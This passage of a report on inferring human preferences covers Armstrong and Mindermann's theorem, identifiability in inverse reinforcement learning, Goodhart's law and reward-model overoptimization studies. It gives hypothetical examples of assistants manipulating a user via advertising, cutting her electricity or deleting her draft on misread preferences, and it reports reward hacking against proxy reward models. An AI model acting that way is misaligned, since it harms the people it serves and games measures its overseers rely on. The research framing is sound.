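Suppose we know Nora's whole policy, π, including how she would answer any question and what she would do with any lock. Armstrong and Mindermann assume this much in order to set aside problems that come from having too little data. They call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy a planner, and the planner includes all of the person's biases. If R is what Nora is after and p is her planner, then

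p(R) = π

The interpreter knows π and wants to find R, but doesn't know p. Any pair that satisfies the equation is compatible with her behavior.

Nora, for example, chooses cake over fruit at lunch. If her planner always picks the better option, cake is worth at least as much to her as fruit. If it always picks the worse one, fruit is worth at least as much to her as cake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is one example. So Nora's behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

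One can put the same point in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains what Nora does, an interpreter needs

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The last factor says how likely people are to plan in each possible way. Without it, the interpreter can't calculate the left-hand side.

An assistant that had to act for Nora in this state of ignorance could do very badly. The regret of a course of action is how far it falls short of the best one under her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result, proved by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2017, that whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. If cake is worth 1 to Nora and fruit −1, bringing her fruit gives a regret of 2, the largest possible. Always bringing cake gives the same regret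 if her tastes are reversed. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no other method has a lower maximum expected regret.

The general proof uses the fact that whatever a course of action loses under R, it gains under −R. Its regrets under R and −R therefore always add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one of them must be at least half that gap.

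This result assumes that every reward function remains plausible. In other areas of learning theory, researchers avoid similar results by giving simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that favoring simpler hypotheses doesn't help here.

### Three bad explanations of the cake

All of the following pairs explain why Nora took the cake.

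| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward |
| Doubly negated | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are |

Each explanation extends to her entire policy. The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in a situation and 0 to everything else. If she would take the fruit when it is at the front of the counter, taking it gets a 1, and if she would trip on a loose stair, tripping gets a 1.

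Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for any compatible pair can be turned into a program for π with one short extra step. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. The three bad explanations can't be much more complex than π either, because each consists of π plus a few simple instructions. Suppose the shortest program for π has a million bits and each extra step adds 200. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,800 bits. The greedy pair is close to that minimum, needing at most 1,000,400 bits, because it takes one step to turn π into a reward function and another to pick the highest reward.

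The argument about negation doesn't depend on these bad explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Reversing the signs twice changes nothing, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose the sensible account is that Nora enjoys reading, dislikes power cuts and gives in to her phone when she is tired. Putting one minus sign on her preferences and another on her planning produces an account in which she hates reading and wants power cuts, but plans against her own preferences and so behaves exactly as she does now. An assistant that acted on this account would cut off her electricity to satisfy the preferences it had inferred.

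Other ways of measuring simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to rewrite the greedy pair so that it takes barely longer to run than π, at least if the planner can read the reward function's code. Without that rewrite, the pair seems slow, because finding the highest reward means checking π once for every available action. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward function, allows a pair that puts all the complexity in the other one. Requiring both to be about equally complex allows a pair that uses the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

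The result depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the one-character program "0" could output the sensible pair, while every other pair would need an enormous program. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same output in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few steps. Ordinary programming languages qualify, so the restriction seems fair, although there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

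They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the bad ones. They argue that a sensible pair has to include the size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what each person would pay. A sensible pair must also include how much of that price was a mistake, and people's judgments about this vary with their culture and even with the order of the questions. This suggests that the pair contains information that isn't in the policy. As further evidence, they point out that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes, despite a very long history of trying.

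The conjecture could be false. If Nora's brain calculates her actions from something like a reward function and a biased planner, the shortest program for π may work the same way. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the greedy one, and anyone who analyzed the greedy pair would find the sensible pair inside it. Physicists similarly divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions. They could call the whole history a single law, using a few extra bits, but this doesn't stop them from learning the ordinary laws. The comparison is encouraging only if human behavior can be divided in a similar way. If Nora's behavior comes from thousands of habits with no separate store of rewards, there may be no sensible pair to find. Even if there is one, the negated pair is just as simple.

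### Ambiguities that matter less

Inferring rewards from behavior is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume a known planner, such as one that always picks the best action or picks better actions more often according to a fixed formula. Even then, several reward functions can fit the same behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged this in 2000, in the paper that first formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal.

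Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose we change Nora's reward function to add 3.6 when she arrives at the bookshop and subtract 4 if she leaves at the next step. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the penalty for leaving is worth 3.6 at the time she arrives, so the two cancel. If she stays, we subtract 0.4 per step, which also adds up to 3.6 over an unlimited stay. She has no more or less reason to visit the shop than before. This kind of change is called potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are best.

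Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turn this into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). An ambiguity is harmless for some purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. They find that for most kinds of data, the ambiguity is harmless if the purpose is to find the best policy in the environment the data came from.

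The ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the bookshop is open half the time, Nora always goes, and going straight home is worth 0. She may value finding it open at 6 and finding it closed at −2, or the reverse, because she likes the walk and dislikes the crowd inside. Under both reward functions, going is worth 2 on average. But if the shop starts opening every day, an assistant should send her there under the first and home under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the chances of each outcome change, a reward function inferred from this kind of data could give the affected actions any value.

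Data from several environments can resolve this. If Nora keeps going once the shop is always open, she evidently likes finding it open. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version for people whose choices are random in a particular way. Watching such a person pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different levels of patience, can determine the rewards up to a constant.

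The kind of comparisons that developers use to train reward models can be even more informative. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between stretches of behavior determine the reward of everything that can happen, if the person's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A judge who makes more mistakes when two options are close reveals how far apart they are, while a perfect judge would reveal only their order.

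Economists have a similar problem when they try to infer patience, rewards and beliefs together. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy doesn't determine all three without further restrictions. Beliefs are easier to infer when the rewards are known, for example if a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. We can plausibly assume those rewards in a sport, but for Nora's evenings the reward is what we want to find out.

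Testing Nora in more environments doesn't help with the cake, since π already covers them all and the three bad explanations fit everything in it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a simple proof of how little a longer record can help. Suppose two possible Noras have exactly the same record, but one wants her phone locked at nine and the other doesn't. A program that recommends the lock with probability q is right about the first with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q, so it must be wrong about one of them at least half the time. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified limits on the possibilities can distinguish such cases. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, though, π already includes everything Nora would say and how she would react to any experiment, so treating one of her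 statements as reliable requires an assumption about her planner.

### Reasons for taking the cake

Interpretationists can accept this mathematics without accepting that Nora could want just anything. In Theorem 1, any rule that turns rewards into behavior counts as a planner. Lewis thinks an interpretation should also give a person good reasons for what she does. Under the indifferent explanation, Nora has no reason to take the cake, since cake and fruit are both worth nothing to her. This explanation technically meets Lewis's condition of fit, because no alternative has a higher expected utility, but someone who wanted nothing would probably not complain about her evenings. Under the negated explanation, Nora has a reason against everything she does.

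The greedy explanation says that Nora took the cake because she wanted to take the cake, which is a reason of sorts. The principles of humanity exclude this explanation because it implies that she wanted every stumble and slip of the tongue for its own sake. Dennett could add that treating Nora as an agent is supposed to take less effort than listing what she does, and the greedy reward function is just such a list.

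This is a good reply, but making it means conceding what Armstrong and Mindermann set out to prove, that an interpreter who uses only fit and simplicity can't find out what people want. The interpreter also needs the principle of humanity or something like it. Even then, many sensible explanations can fit the same behavior, as when Nora takes cake at the counter but chooses fruit when she orders lunch a day ahead.

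| Explanation | Values at the counter | Values when ordering ahead | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants fruit but is impatient | Cake 4, fruit 3.5 | Cake 2, fruit 2.33 | Ordering ahead |
| She wants cake but misjudges her appetite | Cake 5, fruit 4 | Cake 3, fruit 4 | Choosing at the counter |
| She likes cake, but colleagues see advance orders | Cake 5, fruit 4 | Cake 5, fruit 6 | Leaving both choices alone |

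In the first row, cake is worth 4 as soon as she eats it and fruit is worth 7 a day later, but she divides each value by 1 plus the number of days she has to wait. In the second, she orders just after breakfast and undervalues cake by 2 because she is full. In the third, fruit is worth 2 more when her colleagues can see the order, and she makes no mistake.

We can test these explanations to some extent. If she still orders fruit when nobody can see, the third is probably wrong. If she orders cake in advance on days when she has skipped breakfast, that counts against the first and for the second. But that could be because hunger clouds her judgment or because it reminds her how much she likes cake. Both explanations are reasonable, and neither is obviously simpler.

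Armstrong and Mindermann describe another case that matters in practice. If a manipulative advertisement gets Nora to buy something, we can say that she now wants the product and bought it rationally, or that her wants are unchanged and the advertisement overrode her planning. An assistant that gave even a small probability to the first description might have reason to manipulate her. It could choose a want that is very easy to satisfy and make her act on it. The large benefit in the unlikely case that she really has this want could outweigh the small expected loss if she doesn't.

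### Whose standards?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can deduce from behavior alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is somewhat loose, because what Nora wants is not the same as what she ought to have. Someone could use these assumptions to interpret her behavior without having any view about whether cake is good for her.

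Shared human judgment is an obvious source of such standards. It easily excludes the negated explanation, because it is hard to imagine a community whose members interpret each other that way. It is less reliable in closer cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people disagree about what is rational even in a simple gamble, they will probably disagree about whether hunger impairs Nora's judgment.

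For a more neutral standard, we could try a theory of evolution. Our biases may be the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where our ancestors lived, so we could try to work out what behavior was for and separate the goals from the shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, and they clearly don't, since many people use contraception.

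A mentalist would rather look inside the person's head. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But we would have to know that the variable labeled "probability of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labels, so we would first need to interpret its states, and an interpretationist will say that this requires the same standards as before. For a human Alice, it would be easier to see what she does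 when she already knows Bob's cards.

A person's wishes about how to be interpreted seem to deserve special weight. Nora might say, "When I'm hungry, don't take my word for it," and it would be odd to ignore this in favor of what strangers think about hunger. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's views of their own rationality vary with how they are asked, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Relying on Nora's request is also circular, because the request is one more piece of behavior to interpret. On the negated explanation, if she asks to be interpreted sensibly, she wants to be interpreted perversely. We therefore have to rule out this explanation on other grounds before we can take her request at face value.

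Once we have done that, the circle is less worrying. We can start with a provisional interpretation, use it to work out how Nora wants to be interpreted, revise it to match, and repeat. Some standards fail this test. If we trust Nora's words above everything else and she tells us never to trust what she says about food, we have to change our standard. But more than one standard can pass. If we trust her words, we conclude that she wants us to trust them, because she says so. If we trust her choices, we notice that she turns off every device that puts her words first, and conclude that she wants us to trust her choices. Since her wishes about interpretation can confirm either starting point, we can't use them to decide between the two.

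The principle of humanity faces a similar charge of circularity, since we learn what it is reasonable for people to want partly by interpreting people. But the definition of a preference isn't circular, because the principle is about human lives in general and doesn't mention what Nora wants. Interpreting people this way isn't guaranteed to succeed either. If people constantly did things that no reasonable desire could explain, we would have to revise our idea of what is reasonable. The more serious difficulty is that two communities with different ideas of a reasonable desire could reach different verdicts about the cake, each consistent with everything that community knows about people. An interpretationist can't appeal to a further fact about Nora to say which verdict is right. A mentalist thinks there is such a fact but, given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, has no easier way to discover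 it.

### Learning mistakes from data

Even if a learner has to assume something about how people plan, it may be able to assume fairly little and learn the rest. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave their program a short list of possible weaknesses: false beliefs, random error and impatience of the kind in Nora's first explanation. They distinguished naive people, who don't expect to give in to temptation, from sophisticated ones, who plan around it. In one example, someone heading for a vegetarian café stops at a donut shop on the way, while someone else takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together, much as we did for the hungry student.

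In one test, a person ate at a donut shop twice and at the café once, taking a longer route to the café. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that the person preferred donuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 subjects agreed. This shows that the more frequent choice needn't be the preferred one, but it's weak evidence that the program was right. The margin of error on the 54 percent was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided. The program's figure also rose when the researchers had it start by assuming that random error was less likely. Evans and colleagues used people's judgments as the standard and named finding an alternative as a priority for later work.

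A known bias can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a walker who has to pass close to a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational walker stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't reveal which one she prefers. An optimist reveals her preference by taking the risk and heading for the larger reward.

Assuming the wrong weaknesses can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late because he underestimated the work. A learner that assumes his only weakness is impatience might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can write it again.

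Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids, some rational and others shortsighted, overconfident or impatient, with and without random error. They assumed that each person plans in the same way on every grid. This isn't enough, since someone who always seeks R and someone who always avoids −R both plan consistently. So they added one of two assumptions. Either they first trained the learner on some tasks where the person's rewards were given, or they started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behavior. The table shows how much of the possible reward one could obtain by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the twelve kinds of people.

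| What the learner assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | 67.0% |
| People choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Nothing about the planner, but known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| A nearly rational planner as a starting point | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor a rational starting point | 2.6% |

The last row roughly matches what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. For a perfectly rational simulated person, the learner without a starting point predicted 72 percent of her moves on new grids, while the learner with one predicted 64 percent. But acting on the first learner's inferred rewards obtained almost nothing, while acting on the second's obtained 88.5 percent. A developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the first learner.

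Learning the planner also reduced the reward obtained. When the person was rational, a learner with an exact model of how she planned obtained 98.1 percent of the possible reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the neural network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases. The people in their experiments were all simulated, so the researchers could check every inferred reward against the true one. With real people, somebody would have to decide which rewards to treat as known, or what counts as nearly rational, before the learning starts.

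More recent work adds further detail to the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers people's biases from their behavior while accounting for what they attend to. This could help with someone like Mara, who may not think of going for a walk when her phone is beside her. Skalse and Abate welcome more accurate models of this kind, but doubt that any realistic model of human behavior will ever be free of error.

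*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time. Someone new to a canteen may try several dishes before she finds out what she likes, and a reward learner that treats her early choices as settled preferences will misinterpret her. The paper offers guarantees about her rewards if her choices follow a version of the usual formula for random error. If we assume only that she eventually does about as well as if she had always picked the best dish, her choices reveal little beyond which dish is best, though that may be enough for an assistant that only has to order her lunch.

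## What does Goodhart's law say if several interpretations fit equally well?

Under Goodhart's law, optimizing a measure U makes it stop tracking a goal V, such as how well Nora's evenings go by her own ranking. If two interpretations of Nora tie for best, no single ranking defines V, so it is unclear what it means for U to stop tracking what she wants.

### Two versions of the law

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts from 2021, Steiner calls the usual version of the law "Absolute Goodhart". This version compares a proxy with a person's true values, which stay the same whatever anyone infers about her. The proxy may match those values closely in everyday life, but an AI system that maximizes it is likely to push the world into unusual states, where the two can diverge. On this view, the true values are a tiny target and any miss is bad, so learning what people want looks nearly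 hopeless.

Steiner thinks there is no single set of true values to aim at. To infer a person's values, someone has to decide which physical system counts as the person, how to read preferences off it, what to do when they conflict, and how to extend them to new situations. Different reasonable decisions give different values. "Relative Goodhart" therefore compares inferred values only with other inferred values. It recasts the old arguments about how a proxy diverges from the truth as arguments about how optimizing for one model of a person makes it diverge from other reasonable models of her.

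The simplest of these arguments concerns noise. Suppose interpretation A scores each option as X + Z, where X is what it has in common with interpretation B and Z is a quirk of its own. B scores each option as X plus a different quirk. We measure all scores from the average, and assume that X and the two quirks are independent and normally distributed. Among the options that A scores at a,

average score on B = a × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

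If X and Z vary equally, options that A puts 4 points above average are only 2 points above average on B. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives essentially this formula for a proxy that equals the true reward plus noise. (This Gao isn't the economist who re-estimated the insurance data.) But the derivation doesn't require X to be anyone's true values. If we selected options by B's scores instead, A's scores would fall short in the same way.

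The two versions of the law give the same answer in easy cases. A program that keeps a novel open on the e-reader while Nora scrolls hasn't helped her under any reasonable interpretation. For harder cases, *Goodhart*, the last post in the series, names three kinds of failure that don't depend on true values.

An interpretation can be faulted for modeling people in a way they reject. A system that modeled people in the finest possible detail might conclude that they wanted whatever they did, and few people want to be understood that way. This objection doesn't always settle which interpretation is right, because Nora's wishes about how to interpret her can support more than one starting point.

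A system can also settle conflicts between models in a way people dislike. Someone who enjoys dancing and the taste of sugar doesn't want to stay at home eating sugar forever, even if that scores highest under some way of combining the two. Steiner imagines a system that breaks every deadlock between people's moral intuitions by choosing whichever option produces more paperclips. No single decision has to go against the balance of their intuitions, but the pattern is clearly bad.

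Finally, a system can push the world to a point where it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to people. *Goodhart* argues that this happens in the states where our models of people disagree, and so rejects the hope that some wonderful outcome lies among them.

### Does the law need true values?

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi replied to Steiner that Goodhart's law works as an impossibility result. Anyone trying to prove a task impossible should grant as many assumptions as they can that would make the task easier, including that true values exist. If proxies are dangerous even when they have something definite to match, then dropping the assumption of true values makes matters worse, or at least different.

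If several interpretations fit equally well, a learner can settle on any of them. *Goodhart* describes the aim as landing somewhere in a fuzzy region of acceptable values. True values would give the learner something to find, but they would also make every other answer wrong. Whether ties make the problem harder depends on how much the tied interpretations have in common.

Shimi also objected that the reasons for doubting that people have true values show only that good values are hard to infer. Steiner answered that he was criticizing the habit of assuming a utility function and then grading an AI system against it. An interpretationist can give a stronger answer, since on that view, when the best interpretations leave a question about someone's values open, no hidden fact about the person settles it.

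In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a formal argument which shows that Goodhart's law requires few assumptions about V. In the model, resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some features of the world. Suppose happiness, x, and beauty, y, both matter, and resources allow any combination of non-negative values with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, because it can always trade any remaining beauty for more happiness. If it started at x = 3 and y = 3, and overall value is x + y, value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

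Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature that the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, a process that converges on the proxy's maximum eventually leaves things worse than at the start. The condition uses only an ordering of states from better to worse, which can be incomplete, so the result doesn't depend on particular utility numbers.

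We can apply the same test to each of the tied interpretations. Maximizing happiness lowers value from 12 to 4.25 on an interpretation that values x + 3y, but raises it from 18 to about 21.2 on one that values 5x + y. If only x + y and x + 3y are admissible, the system has determinately made things worse. If 5x + y is also admissible, there is no fact about whether it has. Goodhart's law can therefore hold without a unique V, as long as every admissible V gives enough weight to what the proxy leaves out. That condition is plausible when the proxy leaves out someone's health or friendships, but much less plausible when it leaves out Nora's novels.

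Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher (not the Byrne who criticizes interpretivism), raised a practical problem with the advice to stay where our models of people still agree. Sometimes every option is unlike the past because the future is, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. This is a good objection to a flat ban on unfamiliar situations, but a system could still compare unfamiliar options by how sharply the interpretations diverge on them. A new vaccine is unfamiliar, but under nearly every interpretation, nearly everyone prefers not to get ill. The interpretations would diverge sharply on a drug that made people want whatever they already had.

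### Errors on every interpretation

Under Lewis's rule, someone's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the tied interpretations differ. By the same reasoning, a reward model is determinately wrong if every admissible interpretation contradicts its ranking. Neither Lewis nor Steiner applied the rule to reward models, so this extension is the report's own.

Both ways of fitting Mara's thirty choices put walking first, but the method that counts contradicted choices ranked reading above scrolling, while the Bradley–Terry model tied them. If both fits are admissible, a reward model that ranks scrolling first is determinately wrong, because both put walking first.

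Now suppose it is raining and only reading and scrolling are left. A reward model that ties them agrees with the Bradley–Terry fit, and one that puts reading ahead agrees with the other fit, so neither model is in determinate error. A reward model that puts scrolling ahead is in determinate error, because neither fit does so.

A model can avoid determinate error and still lead to a questionable choice. If an assistant uses the model that ranks reading and scrolling equally, a trivial consideration such as a slightly faster loading time can lead it to choose scrolling, even though reading is at least as good under both interpretations and better under one. When no admissible interpretation ranks an option lower than the alternative and some rank it higher, the assistant has a reason to choose that option, even if treating the two as equal would not be a determinate error.

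The rule also catches errors that are easy to miss if we check preferences one at a time. On one interpretation, Nora prefers reading and would welcome a phone lock. On the other, she prefers scrolling and would hate one. An assistant that locks her phone at nine and spends the day finding her new accounts to follow matches each interpretation on one point, but no admissible interpretation supports doing both.

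Whether a reward model is determinately wrong depends on which interpretations count as admissible, and Mara's case is close. If she slips at the best-fitting constant rate, her choices are only about three times as probable under the ranking walk > read > scroll as under scroll > walk > read. A cautious interpreter might count both rankings as admissible, and then a model that ranks scrolling first would not be determinately wrong. More data would help, since the two rankings predict different choices.

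### Acting when the interpretations disagree

Sometimes an assistant has to act even though the interpretations disagree. Suppose Nora's assistant can leave her phone alone, remind her at nine, or lock the phone at nine. The table gives invented values for each option under each of the two interpretations of her evenings.

| Option | If she prefers reading | If she prefers scrolling | Average | Worst case |
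|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the phone alone | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Send a reminder | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Lock the phone | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

An assistant that maximizes the average locks the phone, and one that maximizes the worst case sends the reminder. A third assistant makes a change only if that change is an improvement under every interpretation. It leaves the phone alone, because both changes are worse for Nora if she prefers scrolling.

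The average and the worst case both require a common scale for the two interpretations, and Nora's preferences among gambles don't provide one. Tripling every value in the scrolling column doesn't change any preference, but the average then favors leaving the phone alone (13, against 12.5 and 9), and the worst case now favors the lock (9, against 4 and 2). Acting only on agreement gives the same answer as before, since it uses only the order of the options.

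Researchers meet a version of this problem when they combine several reward models into an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so different models can put the zero in different places. The lowest score among them is then meaningless. The researchers fixed the zero by adding a small penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. This makes the scores usable, but the choice of zero is a convention and doesn't show how much anyone cares.

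*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or taking the average and subtracting a penalty that grows with their disagreement. Averaging gives little protection, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average. Taking the lowest score protects against this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

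Steiner gives an example with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so a system that maximizes the average will serve this meal over one that all ten models rate at 9. Steiner accepts that averaging would be correct if one of the models were true and we didn't know which. In Steiner's view, caution makes sense because no model is the true one, and because people don't want a system to act on one model's extremely high rating when the others return nonsense.

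The contrast seems exaggerated. Someone who believes in one true ranking can also distrust a score of 1,000 out of 10, because a defect in the model is a better explanation than an astonishing meal. Someone who thinks several interpretations are equally correct could still weight them equally. The case for caution depends mostly on the claim that people want it. That is plausible for strange meals, but an assistant would have to check it for everything else.

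Acting only when all admissible interpretations agree also has drawbacks. It favors the status quo, and a single interpretation can block a change that all the others strongly support. In cases like Byrnes's, where every option is new, leaving things alone may not be possible. The approach is most attractive when doing nothing is tolerable, as it is with Nora's phone.

### A gold standard that is also a model

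Most measurements of over-optimization need a stand-in for V. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy while recording the gold score.

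They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score better. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have shifted from what the original model would write. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

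gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of the second d. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, it is back to 0. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies generally did better, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing.

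This is strong evidence about how one fitted model diverges from another, which is what Relative Goodhart is about. The gold model has a special status only because it produced the labels. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and they give the robot hand and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument as examples of what could go wrong there. If the gold model shared a rater's mistake about the hand, the gold score would rise with the proxy and the graph would show no over-optimization.

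*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a larger gold model than earlier work, with 70 billion parameters. It trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters to match the gold model, and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. A formula based on the square root of log M fitted the results well across different proxy sizes, amounts of noise and methods of optimization. This 500-fold increase in comparisons raises that square root by only about 40 percent. The extra comparisons bring a proxy closer to the gold model, but they don't correct the gold model's own errors.

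Researchers disagree about how general the decline is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimization both when developers train language models and when they only select among finished answers, and treats over-optimization as a structural problem with proxies. But an imperfect proxy isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overstates the true reward of every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the best answer by its scores can't cause a systematic decline. The same paper summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among answers, in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

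Optimizing a proxy can also leave the true reward almost unchanged. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the reward that the researchers treated as true stayed close to zero. A client's preferences may be indeterminate in many ways, but only a very odd interpretation would count citations as something she wants for their own sake.

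### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes them

Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to the case of tied interpretations, because they compared reward models with one another as well as with a larger evaluator. At each of three sizes, they trained five small language models from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

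The models were about equally accurate on new comparisons like the ones they were trained on. The largest models judged 71.4 percent of comparisons between Reddit summaries correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 26 percent of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 43 percent if they came from the same run. Random picks would match less than 2 percent of the time.

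The model that chose the summaries also overestimated their quality. By its own scores, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.35, so the improvement was about three-quarters as large by their scores. The formula for A and B predicts this shortfall if the models shared about three-quarters of their variation. The overestimate is an exaggeration rather than a determinate error, since the other models also scored the chosen summaries far above average.

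Reinforcement learning produced actual reversals. The table shows scores from a larger reward model for helpful answers, after training on the smallest models. A lower penalty lets the language model move further from its original behavior.

| Penalty for moving away | One reward model | Average of five, same pretraining | Average of five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
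| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Ensembles help a good deal here, particularly when their members come from different pretraining runs. Whether they used the average score or the lowest mattered much less. When the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 90.0 percent of the time using the average score from an ensemble with different pretraining, 88.3 percent using that ensemble's lowest score, and 85.3 percent using a single model. With the smallest models, the lowest score did slightly better than the average. These results give little support to the theoretical argument for using the worst case, although they come from only one family of models.

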